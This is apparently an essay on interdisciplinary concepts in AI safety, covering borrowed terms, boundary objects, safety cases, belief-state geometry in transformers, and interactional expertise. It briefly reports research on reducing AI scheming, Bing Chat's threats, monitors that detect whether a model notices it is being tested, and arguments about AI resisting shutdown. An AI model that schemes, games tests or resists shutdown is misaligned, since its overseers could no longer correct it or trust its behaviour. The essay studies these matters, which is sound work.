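The word "reward" kept too much of its meaning from psychology when reinforcement learning adopted it. In psychology, a reward is typically something an animal wants, such as food, and behaviour that earns it becomes more common. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model. Behaviour that earns a high number also becomes more common, but the mathematics doesn't imply that the model wants the number or even represents it. Some trained models may come to pursue it, but this has to be established by experiment, not assumed from what the word means for animals.

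Of the three, only "red-teaming" looks much like a pidgin in Galison's sense, because security specialists work at AI companies and can object when colleagues use the word loosely. Biologists had little part in the adoption of "model organism", so it is closer to a metaphor than to a pidgin. Writers can easily check a borrowed word by asking someone from the original field what she would conclude from a sentence that contains it. If she would conclude something false, the sentence needs another clause to clarify the meaning.

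## Objects two fields can share: safety cases and testable predictions

Borrowed words cause trouble when people use them to mean different things without noticing. Two groups can sometimes avoid this by working on the same object while each describes it in its own terms. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a museum that ran this way for decades.

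### The museum at Berkeley

Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908 and chose Joseph Grinnell as its director. Grinnell wanted to know how the environment shapes evolution, so he needed thousands of animals from all over California, with exact records of where each had lived. He depended on Alexander's money and on amateur collectors, university administrators and trappers, many of whom had little interest in his theories; the trappers, for example, mostly wanted to be paid.

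They could still cooperate because they all dealt with the same specimens. Star and Griesemer called this kind of thing a boundary object, which several groups use together while each understands it in its own way. It has to be flexible enough to suit each group's needs but stable enough that everyone recognises it as the same thing. Star and Griesemer distinguished four types: repositories, such as the museum's collection; ideal types, such as a species description that fits no individual animal exactly; standardized forms; and "coincident boundaries", where groups share an outline but fill it in differently. For example, the collectors' maps of California showed roads, trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed zones of climate and wildlife.

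Grinnell also wrote strict rules for collecting and labelling. An amateur who followed them produced a useful specimen even if she had never heard of his theories. The rules lasted, and his course handouts from 1913 resembled the field manuals that Berkeley students were using when Star and Griesemer wrote. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that they tell the director's and the patron's stories much more fully than the collectors', so the cooperation may have looked smoother to the director and the patron than it did to a trapper.

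A boundary object allows less communication than a pidgin. People who speak a pidgin can combine its words into new statements and ask each other questions, but a trapper and a zoologist cannot use a labelled skin to discuss natural selection. However, sharing the skin takes much less work, because neither has to learn how the other talks.

A boundary object must do more than mean different things to different people. Star complained in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010) that many writers had kept only that part of the concept. The original also required a working arrangement around the object, and people who moved back and forth between a loose shared version and precise local ones. Stoytcheva recounts Star's example of the American flag in *The American flag in context*. People see different things in the flag, but Star thought it more interesting to ask whose work intersects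 through it.

Likewise, an engineer and a regulator can both use an AI system's test result only if someone has worked out what each of them should do with it. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* that an object detector with 99% accuracy may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for spotting pedestrians from a self-driving car.

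### Counterfeit boundary objects

Grinnell knew that a trapper didn't see a skin as evidence about evolution, so he wrote rules that made up for the difference. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, call a term a "counterfeit boundary object" when groups give it incompatible meanings and each believes that the others read it the same way. These groups can't make up for the difference because they don't know about it.

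One of their examples is "learning". In developmental psychology, learning changes a person, and the changes build up over a lifetime. Training changes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and Lasser-Chere and colleagues accept that this counts as learning. But the weights normally stay fixed once a company deploys the model. They object when people go from saying that a model learned in training to saying that the deployed agent keeps learning from its users.

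Suppose an engineer tells an office manager that an agent learns, and she corrects one of its mistakes on Monday. If she thinks it learns as a trainee would, she won't expect the same mistake on Tuesday. But the engineer may have meant that the company will use her corrections to train next year's version, or that the software saves notes which the agent may or may not retrieve. They agree that the agent "learns" but expect different things to happen, and neither will notice the difference until Tuesday.

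The word "learning" doesn't always mislead. Machine-learning researchers say "in-context learning" when a model picks up a pattern from the text in front of it, knowing that its weights don't change. Lasser-Chere and colleagues also criticise the EU's AI Act for referring to systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market. But that provision concerns systems whose outputs can feed back into their later inputs, so lawyers and engineers may well mean the same thing.

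Whether a term is counterfeit therefore depends on what the people using it believe, but Lasser-Chere and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis, not a survey. They open with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which made threats and declarations of love in February 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could leave the model "confused", and it limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues concede that an engineer who never thought of the model as a confused person could have chosen the same limit. Researchers could easily collect better evidence by asking the manager and the engineer, separately, to write down what they expect the agent to do on Tuesday.

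### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. It has three parts. A developer might *claim* that a model, released with certain safeguards, will not enable a novice to carry out a serious cyberattack. The *evidence* might be the model's scores on a set of hacking tasks. The *argument* explains why the scores support the claim: any serious attack requires completing at least one of these tasks, the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would, and the model still failed. A critic can then say exactly where she disagrees, for example by accepting every score but arguing that the testers gave up too early.

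Britain introduced safety cases formally for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Nuclear engineers can also put numbers on much of the argument. Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in ten years, that its backup generators then fail one time in a thousand, and that when they do, the operators fail to restore cooling one time in ten. This sequence of events damages the reactor's core with a frequency of

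0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year,

or once in 100,000 years. The engineers add up all the sequences they can think of and compare the total with a limit. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, a 2024 essay, gives the US regulator's limit for new designs as 1 in 10,000 per year. Four hundred reactors that only just met it would damage a core about once every 25 years.

Americans usually call this calculation probabilistic risk assessment, and in a British safety case it would be one piece of evidence among others. The calculation depends on knowing how failures are connected. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the resulting tsunami flooded the generators, so a one-in-a-thousand estimate of generator failure, based on ordinary power cuts, would have been far too low.

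*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* proposes the safety case as a boundary object for AI safety. Applied scientists would build it out of tests and experiments, and policymakers could write it into law as a requirement. Basic researchers, such as physicists and mathematicians, would draw questions from it, because each weak step in the argument marks something nobody understands yet. The essay compares assessing AI risk today to estimating the risk of a reactor without nuclear physics, and concedes that robust safety cases for advanced AI are still hypothetical.

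That concession weakens the comparison with Grinnell's collectors, who had actual skins to pass around. A document that nobody can yet write doesn't organise anyone's work, so it fails Star's stricter standard. But less ambitious versions exist. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024 and has since published sketches and templates, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

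### What safety engineers think was lost

Feakins and colleagues work at the University of York, in a field that has used safety cases for decades. They welcome AI developers' interest but argue that the borrowed version leaves out much of what made the original useful.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of AI safety cases. In other industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they scrap the system, whereas AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model that already exists. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the case. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers come close to arguing that a model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it at the end of development.

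They also find gaps in the structure. One published template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting them. Other writers start from a list of catastrophes without the systematic search for hazards that normally comes first. In an influential 2024 framework, Joshua Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe in terms of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage exceeds that threshold, and who decides this.

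Researchers on the AI side had already accepted some of this. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions, but wrote that others could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute discuss risk assessment and steps during development, and list the choice of notation and of the top-level claim among their open problems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a leading safety engineering method for judging how much confidence to place in a case, to a template about cyber misuse. Feakins and colleagues know about the first two efforts and consider them insufficient. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, argues instead that writing a safety case is bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins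 and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development.

The complaint about timing seems right, because developers make many decisions during training that affect safety, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data, and they could easily record their reasons. But while an engineer can calculate how a turbine blade will bend before anyone builds it, nobody can calculate how a change to the training data will affect a model's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation. Good early decisions are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they are in aerospace, and safety cases for AI have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from their field to struggle with AI.

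Their own example shows the difficulty. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. This is a large improvement, but both rates are percentages of test scenarios. To convert them into a yearly frequency of accidents, somebody would need to know how often such situations arise in real use, whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests, and how often scheming leads to harm.

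The term "safety case" may itself be starting to mean different things in different fields. An aviation regulator who reads in a company's policy that it will prepare a safety case may expect a record going back to the first design decisions, while the company means a report written shortly before release. Some people have already misunderstood the term. Feakins and colleagues quote a paper by Bowen and colleagues which says that, under British military standards from 1997, evaluators only need to confirm one compelling safety case and then "testing can stop". In fact, the military keeps reassessing its equipment until the equipment is retired. A developer could prevent much of this confusion by stating on the first page which part of the system's life the case covers.

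### A prediction from physics

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* includes computational mechanics among the basic sciences that could help. Physicists developed this formalism to study how predictable chaotic systems are. Alignment researchers had little reason to read about it until 2024, when some of its specialists used it to predict what they would find inside a neural network.

The prediction starts from an observer who watches a source of symbols. Suppose the source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1). The observer knows this but starts watching at a random moment, so she gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. Then she sees a 1. The fixed 1 always produces a 1 and the coin does so half the time, so she now thinks the coin toss is twice as likely to come next as the fixed 0. If she then sees another 1, she knows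 it came from the coin toss and that a 0 comes next.

Her three probabilities make up her *belief state*. If *η* is the belief state written as a row of numbers, and *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> is a table of the chances that the source will emit symbol *x* while moving from each hidden state to each other one, then after seeing *x* she should update to

*η*′ = *ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup> / (*ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup>**1**)

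where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Two belief states can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for the one after it. If the observer's first two symbols are 0 and 1, she knows that the next symbol is a coin toss and the one after it is a 0. If they are 1 and 0, she again gives even odds for the next symbol, but a probability of 3/4 that the one after it is a 1. If she remembered only the odds for the next symbol, she would predict worse one step later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, therefore expected that a network trained only to predict the next symbol would still encode the whole belief state. "Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about whether the network has a mind.

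They tested this on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. After any sequence of letters, the ideal observer assigns a probability to each hidden state. These three probabilities add up to one, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points for all the sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next letter without giving it any information about the hidden states. They then fed it every possible sequence up to its maximum length. For each sequence, they calculated the correct belief state *b* and recorded *a*, the 64 numbers in the transformer's residual stream, the running record that each layer reads and adds to. They used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix *W* and constants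 *c* that made *Wa* + *c* as close as possible to *b*.

The fractal appeared when they plotted the results. It had emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each sequence had the wrong one, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting procedure.

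The result was less neat for a second source, which repeatedly emits two coin tosses and then a symbol that shows whether they differed. Shai and colleagues found the belief states only when they combined all the layers, not in the final layer or any other single layer. Their explanation is that the last layer needs only the odds for the next symbol and can drop the rest. Distances between the network's encodings matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol odds (0.31). Shai and colleagues used computational mechanics to decide what information to look for, but they needed experiments to find where it was and in what form. The theory left them free to look in several places, and it doesn't require a linear encoding, as somebody had built a transformer by hand that solved this task perfectly without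 one.

### What later experiments added

Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and did not show that the network used the belief states it encoded. Several groups have since worked on these gaps.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) looked halfway through a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 and found a fractal with a different shape from the one an ideal observer's beliefs would form. The ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention handles all the earlier symbols in parallel and adds up their contributions. So they rewrote the equation to start from the long-run average belief and add a separate correction for each earlier symbol. The new equation matched the fractal. It also implied that a symbol's influence should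 shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past, 0.55 for one of their settings, and the trained network's attention followed that pattern closely. Although changing a theory after a mismatch is usually suspicious, this change came from a known fact about transformers and led to new numerical predictions that could have been wrong.

Another revision contradicted a published expectation. Shai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their result "strongly suggests" that a network needs as many dimensions as the source has hidden states to predict as well as possible. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent sources running at once, with each combination of outputs encoded as a single symbol. Each source had three latent dimensions, so tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.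 Tracking the sources separately would take only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10, and they proved that this loses nothing when the sources are independent. The network needed 11 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas tracking every combination would have needed 135. Larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. The paper presents this as a further reduction in dimensions rather than a correction, but the two papers together show that the earlier expectation was too high.

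These networks were all small and were trained on data from the same sources they were later tested on. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead used six ordinary language models with downloadable weights. Balcells and colleagues gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 artificial sources, 30 of which were newly designed and so unlikely to be in its training data. Linear maps recovered the correct belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. They then altered the activations at the last ten positions to encode the belief state from a different sequence, and the model's predictions shifted to fit it. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. These results are good evidence that the models use something in this part of their activations.

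The intervention may have worked only by changing the odds for the next symbol, which can be calculated directly from the belief state. Balcells and colleagues tried to separate these odds from the other information in the belief state, but could not establish whether that extra information affects later predictions. They also chose sources that the models predict well, and the smallest model did no better on 10 of the 40 sources than a predictor that looks only at the previous symbol.

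Ordinary English is harder because nobody knows its hidden states, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for triangles and similar shapes in the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidates. For five of them, position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature in at least one of two tests. According to the results table, none of three randomly assembled groups passed, although one did according to the table's caption. When Levinson tried to steer the model's writing with these shapes, most candidates did no better than the random groups. He calls the evidence preliminary.

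Simplex, where Shai and Riechers work, took part in or supported all of these studies. The methods are simple enough for others to repeat, and it would be useful for a group with no stake in the theory to do so.

### What each kind of object can settle

People can share a safety case without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. A company and its critics can point to the same step of the argument, even if the company accepts it and the critics reject it. This makes safety cases useful for organising a disagreement, but events rarely resolve the disagreement. If a model had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, it would probably run for decades without one, and both sides could reasonably keep their opinions throughout.

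A prediction can be proved wrong much sooner. A machine-learning researcher who has never studied chaotic systems can run the regression and see whether the fractal appears, just as the geometers could compare their curve count with the physicists'. But the question has to be narrow. An R² of 0.9 shows that a model encodes most of the information about an artificial source, but not whether the same method could reveal something dangerous in a model that a customer is using, and nobody has yet used it for that.

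Researchers can get some of both advantages by putting predictions inside safety cases. Suppose a developer's safety case depends on a monitor that reads a model's activations to detect whether the model has noticed it is being tested. Before the monitor is tried on a model its builders have never examined, they could predict how accurate it will be, and the safety engineers could decide how accurate it needs to be. If the monitor then falls short, the safety engineers can remove that part of the case without knowing any computational mechanics.

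## Interactional expertise: learning a field's language without doing its work

Whoever chooses which predictions are worth putting in a safety case needs to understand both fields. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, argues that a person can come to understand a second field by talking to the people in it, without doing their work. His main example is himself. In 1972 he first interviewed physicists who were searching for gravitational waves, and from the mid-1990s he spent about ten years travelling to nearly all their conferences. He had studied no physics beyond A-level, the exams British pupils take at 18. But according to Physics World, he noticed over lunch one day that he was having a seamless conversation with a group of these physicists.

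### What talk can teach

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as building a detector or proving a theorem. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's technical talk, gained through long conversation with its members, without the ability to do its work. People who do the work are normally fluent too, so Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call someone who has only fluency a "special" interactional expert. By their standard, such an expert should be able to make technical judgements as sound as a practitioner's, even if she could never carry them out.

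Their argument starts from a difference between a group and its members. A language for talking about tennis could not develop if nobody played, but someone who has never held a racket can learn that language from players. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, imagines a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth, and claims that she could in principle understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, purely by discussing it at length with players.

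Specialists already learn about most of their own field by talking to colleagues. One gravitational-wave physicist designs the suspensions for mirrors and another analyses data. Neither can do the other's job, but talking lets them fit their work together. Collins concludes that, compared with either physicist, an outsider who talks as they do lacks only one of the field's many practical skills. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it overlooks that both physicists have spent years doing physics of some kind, which may be part of why they understand each other so well.

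Collins and Evans also propose the strong interactional hypothesis, which says that after enough immersion, an interactional expert would be indistinguishable from a contributory expert in any test that uses language alone. They present it as a bold conjecture and say they didn't really believe it when they began testing it on blind people. They also admit that it is hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on too little immersion. A critic can also attribute a success to practice the person picked up along the way.

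### An argument about noise

Collins's dispute with Barry Barish in 2000 illustrates this kind of understanding. Barish directed LIGO, which was building detectors that use lasers to measure tiny changes in the length of their four-kilometre arms. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, believed that the team needed to do more research on the noise in its existing prototype, which had 40-metre arms, before it could build the large machines with confidence. Collins put Spero's case to Barish.

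Barish replied with a strong argument that there was little left to learn from the prototype. A gravitational wave stretches an arm in proportion to its length, so an arm a hundred times longer gives a signal a hundred times larger. The prototype's noise was already about as low as the large detectors required, and their longer arms would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed.

Collins asked whether the prototype had been using "power recycling", which sends laser light back into the detector to make the beam stronger. It had not, but the large detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether some noise could depend on power recycling. "Of course," said Barish, but he called such noise technical rather than fundamental, meaning that removing it would be hard and boring but possible.

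Collins had found a real gap in the argument without calculating anything. The general case came from Spero, but Collins had to choose the follow-up question himself in the middle of a conversation. The gap didn't show that Barish was wrong, and LIGO's detectors recorded a gravitational wave in 2015. Collins accepted that Barish should make the decision because Barish had to take responsibility for it.

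Research managers and reviewers often work this way. Collins sat in on technical committees, including high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation, and saw people discussing the results of calculations and experiments without performing any. A peer reviewer has rarely used the exact methods in the paper she is reviewing. The manager of a large project has to choose between technologies she could not build herself, and the people who can build them have to respect her choice. A research manager at an AI company is in much the same position when she has to fund one of two interpretability projects without having worked on either. Most of these people have done technical work of their own, though, so their success is weaker evidence than Collins's of how much people can learn about a field by talking.

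### Testing fluency with imitation games

Collins and Evans measured fluency by adapting the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who pretends to. In 2004 they began running the game with colour-blind people. In one version, a judge with ordinary colour vision questioned another person with ordinary vision and a colour-blind person who pretended to have it. In the other, the judge was colour-blind and a person with ordinary vision pretended to be colour-blind.

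Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about red and green, but people with ordinary vision seldom hear much about being colour-blind. Collins and Evans therefore correctly predicted that colour-blind people would be better at pretending. Collins gives no figures for this result, but he does for the same game with blind people. Blind players passed as sighted 86% of the time, whereas sighted players passed as blind only 13% of the time.

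A larger independent experiment found a much smaller difference between blind and sighted judges. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a road at traffic lights, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges decided whether each of the 32 descriptions was genuine. Arsal and colleagues measured the judges' ability to tell with a statistic called *d*′, which is zero for someone who is guessing. Blind judges scored 0.94 at spotting sighted pretenders. Sighted judges scored 0.67 at spotting blind pretenders, although the earlier result implied a score of about zero. A judge with no bias towards either answer would be right about 68% of the time with the first score and 63% with the second.

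The judges could not ask questions of their own, which may have changed the result. But the descriptions suggest another reason blind players did so well in the original game. Truthful descriptions averaged 338 words from blind people and 85 from sighted people. Sighted people have less to say about crossing a road, so someone pretending to be sighted has less to get wrong. Immersion may explain only part of the difference.

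Arsal and colleagues also tested 39 sighted specialists, with an average of 13 years' experience, who teach blind people to get around. The specialists scored 0.68 at spotting sighted people pretending to be blind, compared with 0.44 for sighted people who rarely met anyone blind. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.076).

### A sociologist among physicists

Collins then took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and the other two chose Collins as the physicist. *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) points out that Evans also took a test. He knew a lot about the subject but had not spent time with the physicists,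 and he failed.

The result is striking, but it compares one sociologist with one physicist on seven questions. If the physicist happened to write vague answers, the judges couldn't have told the two apart, however much Collins knew. If the two judges who did choose were guessing, there was a one in four chance that both would pick Collins. It also helped Collins that the rules excluded mathematical questions, that nobody asked personal questions such as who had supervised his doctorate, and that the organisers edited out obvious signs of style.

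By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes a more elaborate game he arranged to see how much he had forgotten. A physicist at Cardiff set eight questions, such as whether one could separate the signals from two pairs of neutron stars that merged one second apart. Nine people answered them: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his research. The markers saw all 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the maximum score per person was 32.

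| Who marked | Gravitational-wave physicists' answers | Collins's answers | Other physicists' answers | Social scientists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's research | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| 2 physicists from distant fields | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |

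The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues. The other physicists did badly, although they worked in the same department and at least one had attended seminars on gravitational waves and read papers on the subject for committees. They scored 19 points, an average of 2.4 per answer, where 2 meant "unconvincing".

The marking results matter more for anyone who has to judge unfamiliar research. When specialists did the marking, the scores of the gravitational-wave physicists and the social scientists differed by ten points. The gap was only four points when physicists from distant fields did the marking, and zero when ordinary social scientists did. General knowledge of physics was little help in recognising who understood gravitational-wave physics. An alignment team could similarly misjudge a control theorist's expertise if it relied on a mathematician from a neighbouring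 field to assess it.

The samples are tiny. Nine people answered and eleven marked, and Collins organised the game, competed in it and marked it. Only two of the markers were physicists from distant fields, one in theoretical optics and one in particle physics, and they disagreed. One gave the specialists 25 points and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other gave all four groups between 17 and 19. Collins suspects that style influenced the first, but that marker may also have noticed something missing from Collins's answers that the specialists overlooked. A gap of ten points is probably real, but a gap of two is weak evidence of a difference.

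### How fluency goes out of date

One of the eight questions was which kinds of noise a detector could avoid by being underground and very cold. Collins thought the main reason for going underground was to avoid gravity gradients, small changes in the pull of gravity on the mirrors as matter moves nearby. He had learned that these came mostly from wind changing the density of the air, which a shallow tunnel would avoid. He decided he was right and the physicists were wrong.

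After a lot of inquiries, he found out he was ten years behind. Physicists had since worked out that the wind had little effect, and that the serious problem was tiny ripples in the ground caused by seismic waves. Avoiding those requires going much deeper.

Collins did not feel that he had forgotten anything. He was repeating something that had been true when he learned it, and he marked his own answers higher than the specialists did. He thinks that a short conversation could have repaired the technical gaps, but that relearning whose opinions to take seriously would take years. Alignment research changes faster than the design of gravitational-wave detectors, so a philosopher who learned to talk to alignment researchers in 2023 and then stopped talking to them may already be making similar mistakes.

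### Does understanding require practice?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1967 that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. In a debate with Collins that began in the early 1990s and lasted until Dreyfus died in 2017, he maintained that nobody can understand a practice without being very good at it. Collins replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth, but she spoke fluently and had learned about the world mostly through conversation. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger answered that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and could build on that. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, add that Collins misunderstands what it means to have a body, and that his sociological perspective worsens the misunderstanding.

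Collins answers that if a body like Madeleine's is enough, then one can learn almost everything about a practice from conversation. He also accuses the philosophers of confusing the group with the individual. Lions as a group would have no word for "chair" because their knees don't bend as ours do, but a lion cub that could talk and grew up among people would learn to recognise chairs. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment*, Collins (2016) concludes that language is at least as important as bodily practice for understanding the world, and often more so. He and Evans have since conceded that certain conditions present from birth may affect how the brain develops, and that Sacks is not a reliable source on this question because he was writing for a different purpose.

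Language models complicate the debate for both sides. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a Turing test in Finland without having a human body or spending years socializing with Finns. Dreyfus's supporters could say that passing doesn't demonstrate understanding, but then Collins's success against the physicists doesn't either.

For alignment research, the important question is whether doing some of a field's work adds anything to talking about it. The sociologist Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people who were more deeply involved in a practice understood it better. Collins and Evans reply that such people also hear more of the talk, so the finding doesn't show which of the two made the difference. Their objection is fair, but it also applies to Collins, who spent years visiting laboratories as well as talking over dinner. Ribeiro and Lima later argued that being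 physically close to the work matters. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) call this idea ambiguous and irrelevant to the concept of interactional expertise. Even if they are right about the concept, a team that wants someone to learn control engineering still needs to know whether video calls are enough or she should sit in the laboratory, which is the safer choice until somebody finds out.

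### Where talking ends and contributing begins

Another philosopher, Goddiksen, questioned whether the two kinds of expertise are as distinct as Collins and Evans suggest, and gave more credit to what people learn in classrooms. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, replied that this leaves out tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn from each other but can't put into words. Collins and Evans agreed, saying that a teaching assistant is an expert in science as taught in classrooms, which is very different from research.

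Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, concede that they have never found a clear boundary between interactional and contributory expertise. A peer reviewer relies mainly on interactional expertise, but a good review improves the paper and so contributes to the field. They find literary critics hard to classify for the same reason. They call such cases "philosophically irritating" but doubt that these cause serious problems in practice.

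The boundary between speaking a field's language and doing its work is much clearer in detector building, where someone either can or cannot align a laser, than in philosophy or the parts of alignment research that consist of essays and comments. Someone who can follow an argument about whether an AI system would resist being switched off and point out a hidden assumption in it is already doing a good part of the work. Fluency should therefore let an alignment researcher do more in philosophy than in control engineering.

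Plaisance and Kennedy want a broader definition. They would count someone as an interactional expert if she has learned the language through immersion and can "interact interestingly" with specialists, a phrase Collins and Evans themselves used in 2002. They think the imitation game has become too important, because it rewards people for sounding like everyone else when their main value may be that they think differently. Their best example is the American AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research. Researchers had assumed they must show a drug to be safe before doctors could prescribe it. The activists pointed out that for people with a fatal disease and no other treatment, a risky drug might be better than nothing, and they got the testing procedures changed. But they were openly critical of the medical establishment and had no academic training, so a judge in the imitation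 game might easily have picked them out.

Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the imitation game, and that most of their experiments compare groups and so provide little evidence about individuals. They object to the broader definition because it could include people who only think they understand. For example, some parents saw signs of autism in their children soon after a measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccination and became convinced that the vaccine was responsible. They cared deeply and had a lot to say, but this gave them no understanding of vaccine safety. Collins and Evans suggest asking anyone who claims interactional expertise how long they have spent among the specialists and what kinds of question they would fail on in an imitation game.

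Plaisance and Kennedy also insist on fluency and immersion, so the two sides mainly disagree about how to treat someone who is fluent but sounds different. The later gravitational-wave game suggests a compromise. Its markers scored each answer separately and did not have to guess who was the impostor, so an activist who explained a drug trial correctly in her own words could have done well under this kind of scoring.

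### When the work is proof

Collins could not do a single calculation in gravitational-wave physics, but the first game excluded mathematics, so he didn't have to. He and Evans defended the rule by arguing that physicists don't use mathematics when they sit in meetings or referee papers, and that many hardly need it at all. In *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's reviewer of their book found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who told him that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer would rather have a paper on gravitational waves refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass the test, because the physicist would know basic physics and have experience with mathematics, instruments and data.

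The later game offers some evidence against the reviewer, since other physicists did much worse than Collins and physicists from distant fields were poor markers. But the players had to give explanations, and nobody tested them on a paper with a mistake in it. The particle physicist might have found a wrong sign in a derivation that Collins would have had to take on trust. Collins once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis himself and ended up in another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans later described the attempt as "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

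So fluency is not enough when the work is proof, but it still helps in deciding what a proof is useful for. Someone who talks regularly with people who train AI systems could read Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about proxy goals and ask whether the features the proxy omits are really independent in those systems. Like Collins's question to Barish, hers would be about whether the case that was studied differs from the case that matters. But to check the proof itself, she would have to follow the mathematics or find someone who can.

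She also learns only the conditions of a theorem that people mention. If every control engineer assumes that a system is linear, meaning that its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each, they may not mention linearity for months, even though the first line of the proof states it.

### Ambassadors, recruits and consultants

An alignment team that needs another field's knowledge can send someone to learn the language, recruit someone who already has the expertise, or pay for a specified piece of work. Collins and colleagues call the person sent to learn the language an ambassador, because she speaks for the other field when she returns. Gravitational-wave physicists, for instance, had to decide how often to alert astronomers to possible detections, and they learned from an email circulated among them in December 2016 that the astronomers would prefer too many alerts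 to too few. An ambassador to control engineering could similarly tell her team how engineers would understand a word like "stable". She probably could not prove a new theorem, and she would have to keep visiting to avoid the trouble Collins had with gravity gradients.

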